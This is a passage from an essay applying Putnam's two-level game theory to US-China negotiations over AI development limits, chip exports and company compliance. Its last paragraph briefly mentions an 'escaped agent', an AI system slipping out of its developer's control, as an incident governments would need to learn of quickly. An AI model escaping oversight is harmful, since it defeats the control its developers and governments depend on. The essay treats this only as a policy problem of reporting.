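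A company that asks for limits can enlarge a win-set, much as Schmidt's allies did at Bonn. If support from Anthropic and OpenAI raised the American limit from 4 to 5, the possible deals would run from 3 to 5. But Beijing could then push for 5, because Trump could no longer say that his companies would never accept it. A president who wanted the mildest possible deal would therefore do better if the companies objected to limits.

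A single scale also leaves out chips, which the governments are bargaining over. Anthropic wants limits on developers and strict controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia wants to sell China the chips. Beijing objects to a slowdown that leaves the controls in place, so the obvious bargain would combine limits on both countries' developers with more chips for China. That would please Nvidia and anger Anthropic. Without the extra chips, Anthropic would be satisfied but Beijing probably wouldn't sign. Putnam saw that dealing with several issues at once can create new coalitions, but here it may break up the coalition that favours restraint.

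Unlike a legislature, AI companies have no vote on a treaty. The US government can force a company to stop, as Anthropic found in June, but nobody can lawfully force Congress to ratify. Companies also have to keep complying with a treaty after senators have voted for it. Putnam's broad idea of ratification covers some of this, since a company that quietly ignores a deal is acting rather like a union that won't cooperate with spending cuts. But his theory is better at explaining what a government can promise than whether its companies will comply.

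### Where a third level is needed

Putnam allowed for more than two levels. When the United States negotiates over farm trade with Europe, ministers from every member state must agree, and each government must then win acceptance at home. He warned that adding levels eventually makes the analysis too complicated to be worth it.

For AI, it makes sense to add at least one more level below the domestic table, where companies decide how to behave towards their own government and one another. A company may support a limit only if it believes its competitors will obey it too. Suppose a deal binds five companies in each of two countries, and each company has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is about 35%. One violation wouldn't necessarily ruin the deal, but the other country could mistake it for deliberate cheating by a government that knew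 nothing about it. Each government would have to inspect its own companies well enough to convince the other government that they were complying.

Even the incident channel needs this third level, because officials can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent until they hear from its developer. Developers normally have 15 days to report, even in California. China's internet regulator has the same problem, if it did learn from Anthropic that Chinese developers were leaking police data. Both governments could therefore staff the channel day and night and still learn of an incident too late to warn each other.
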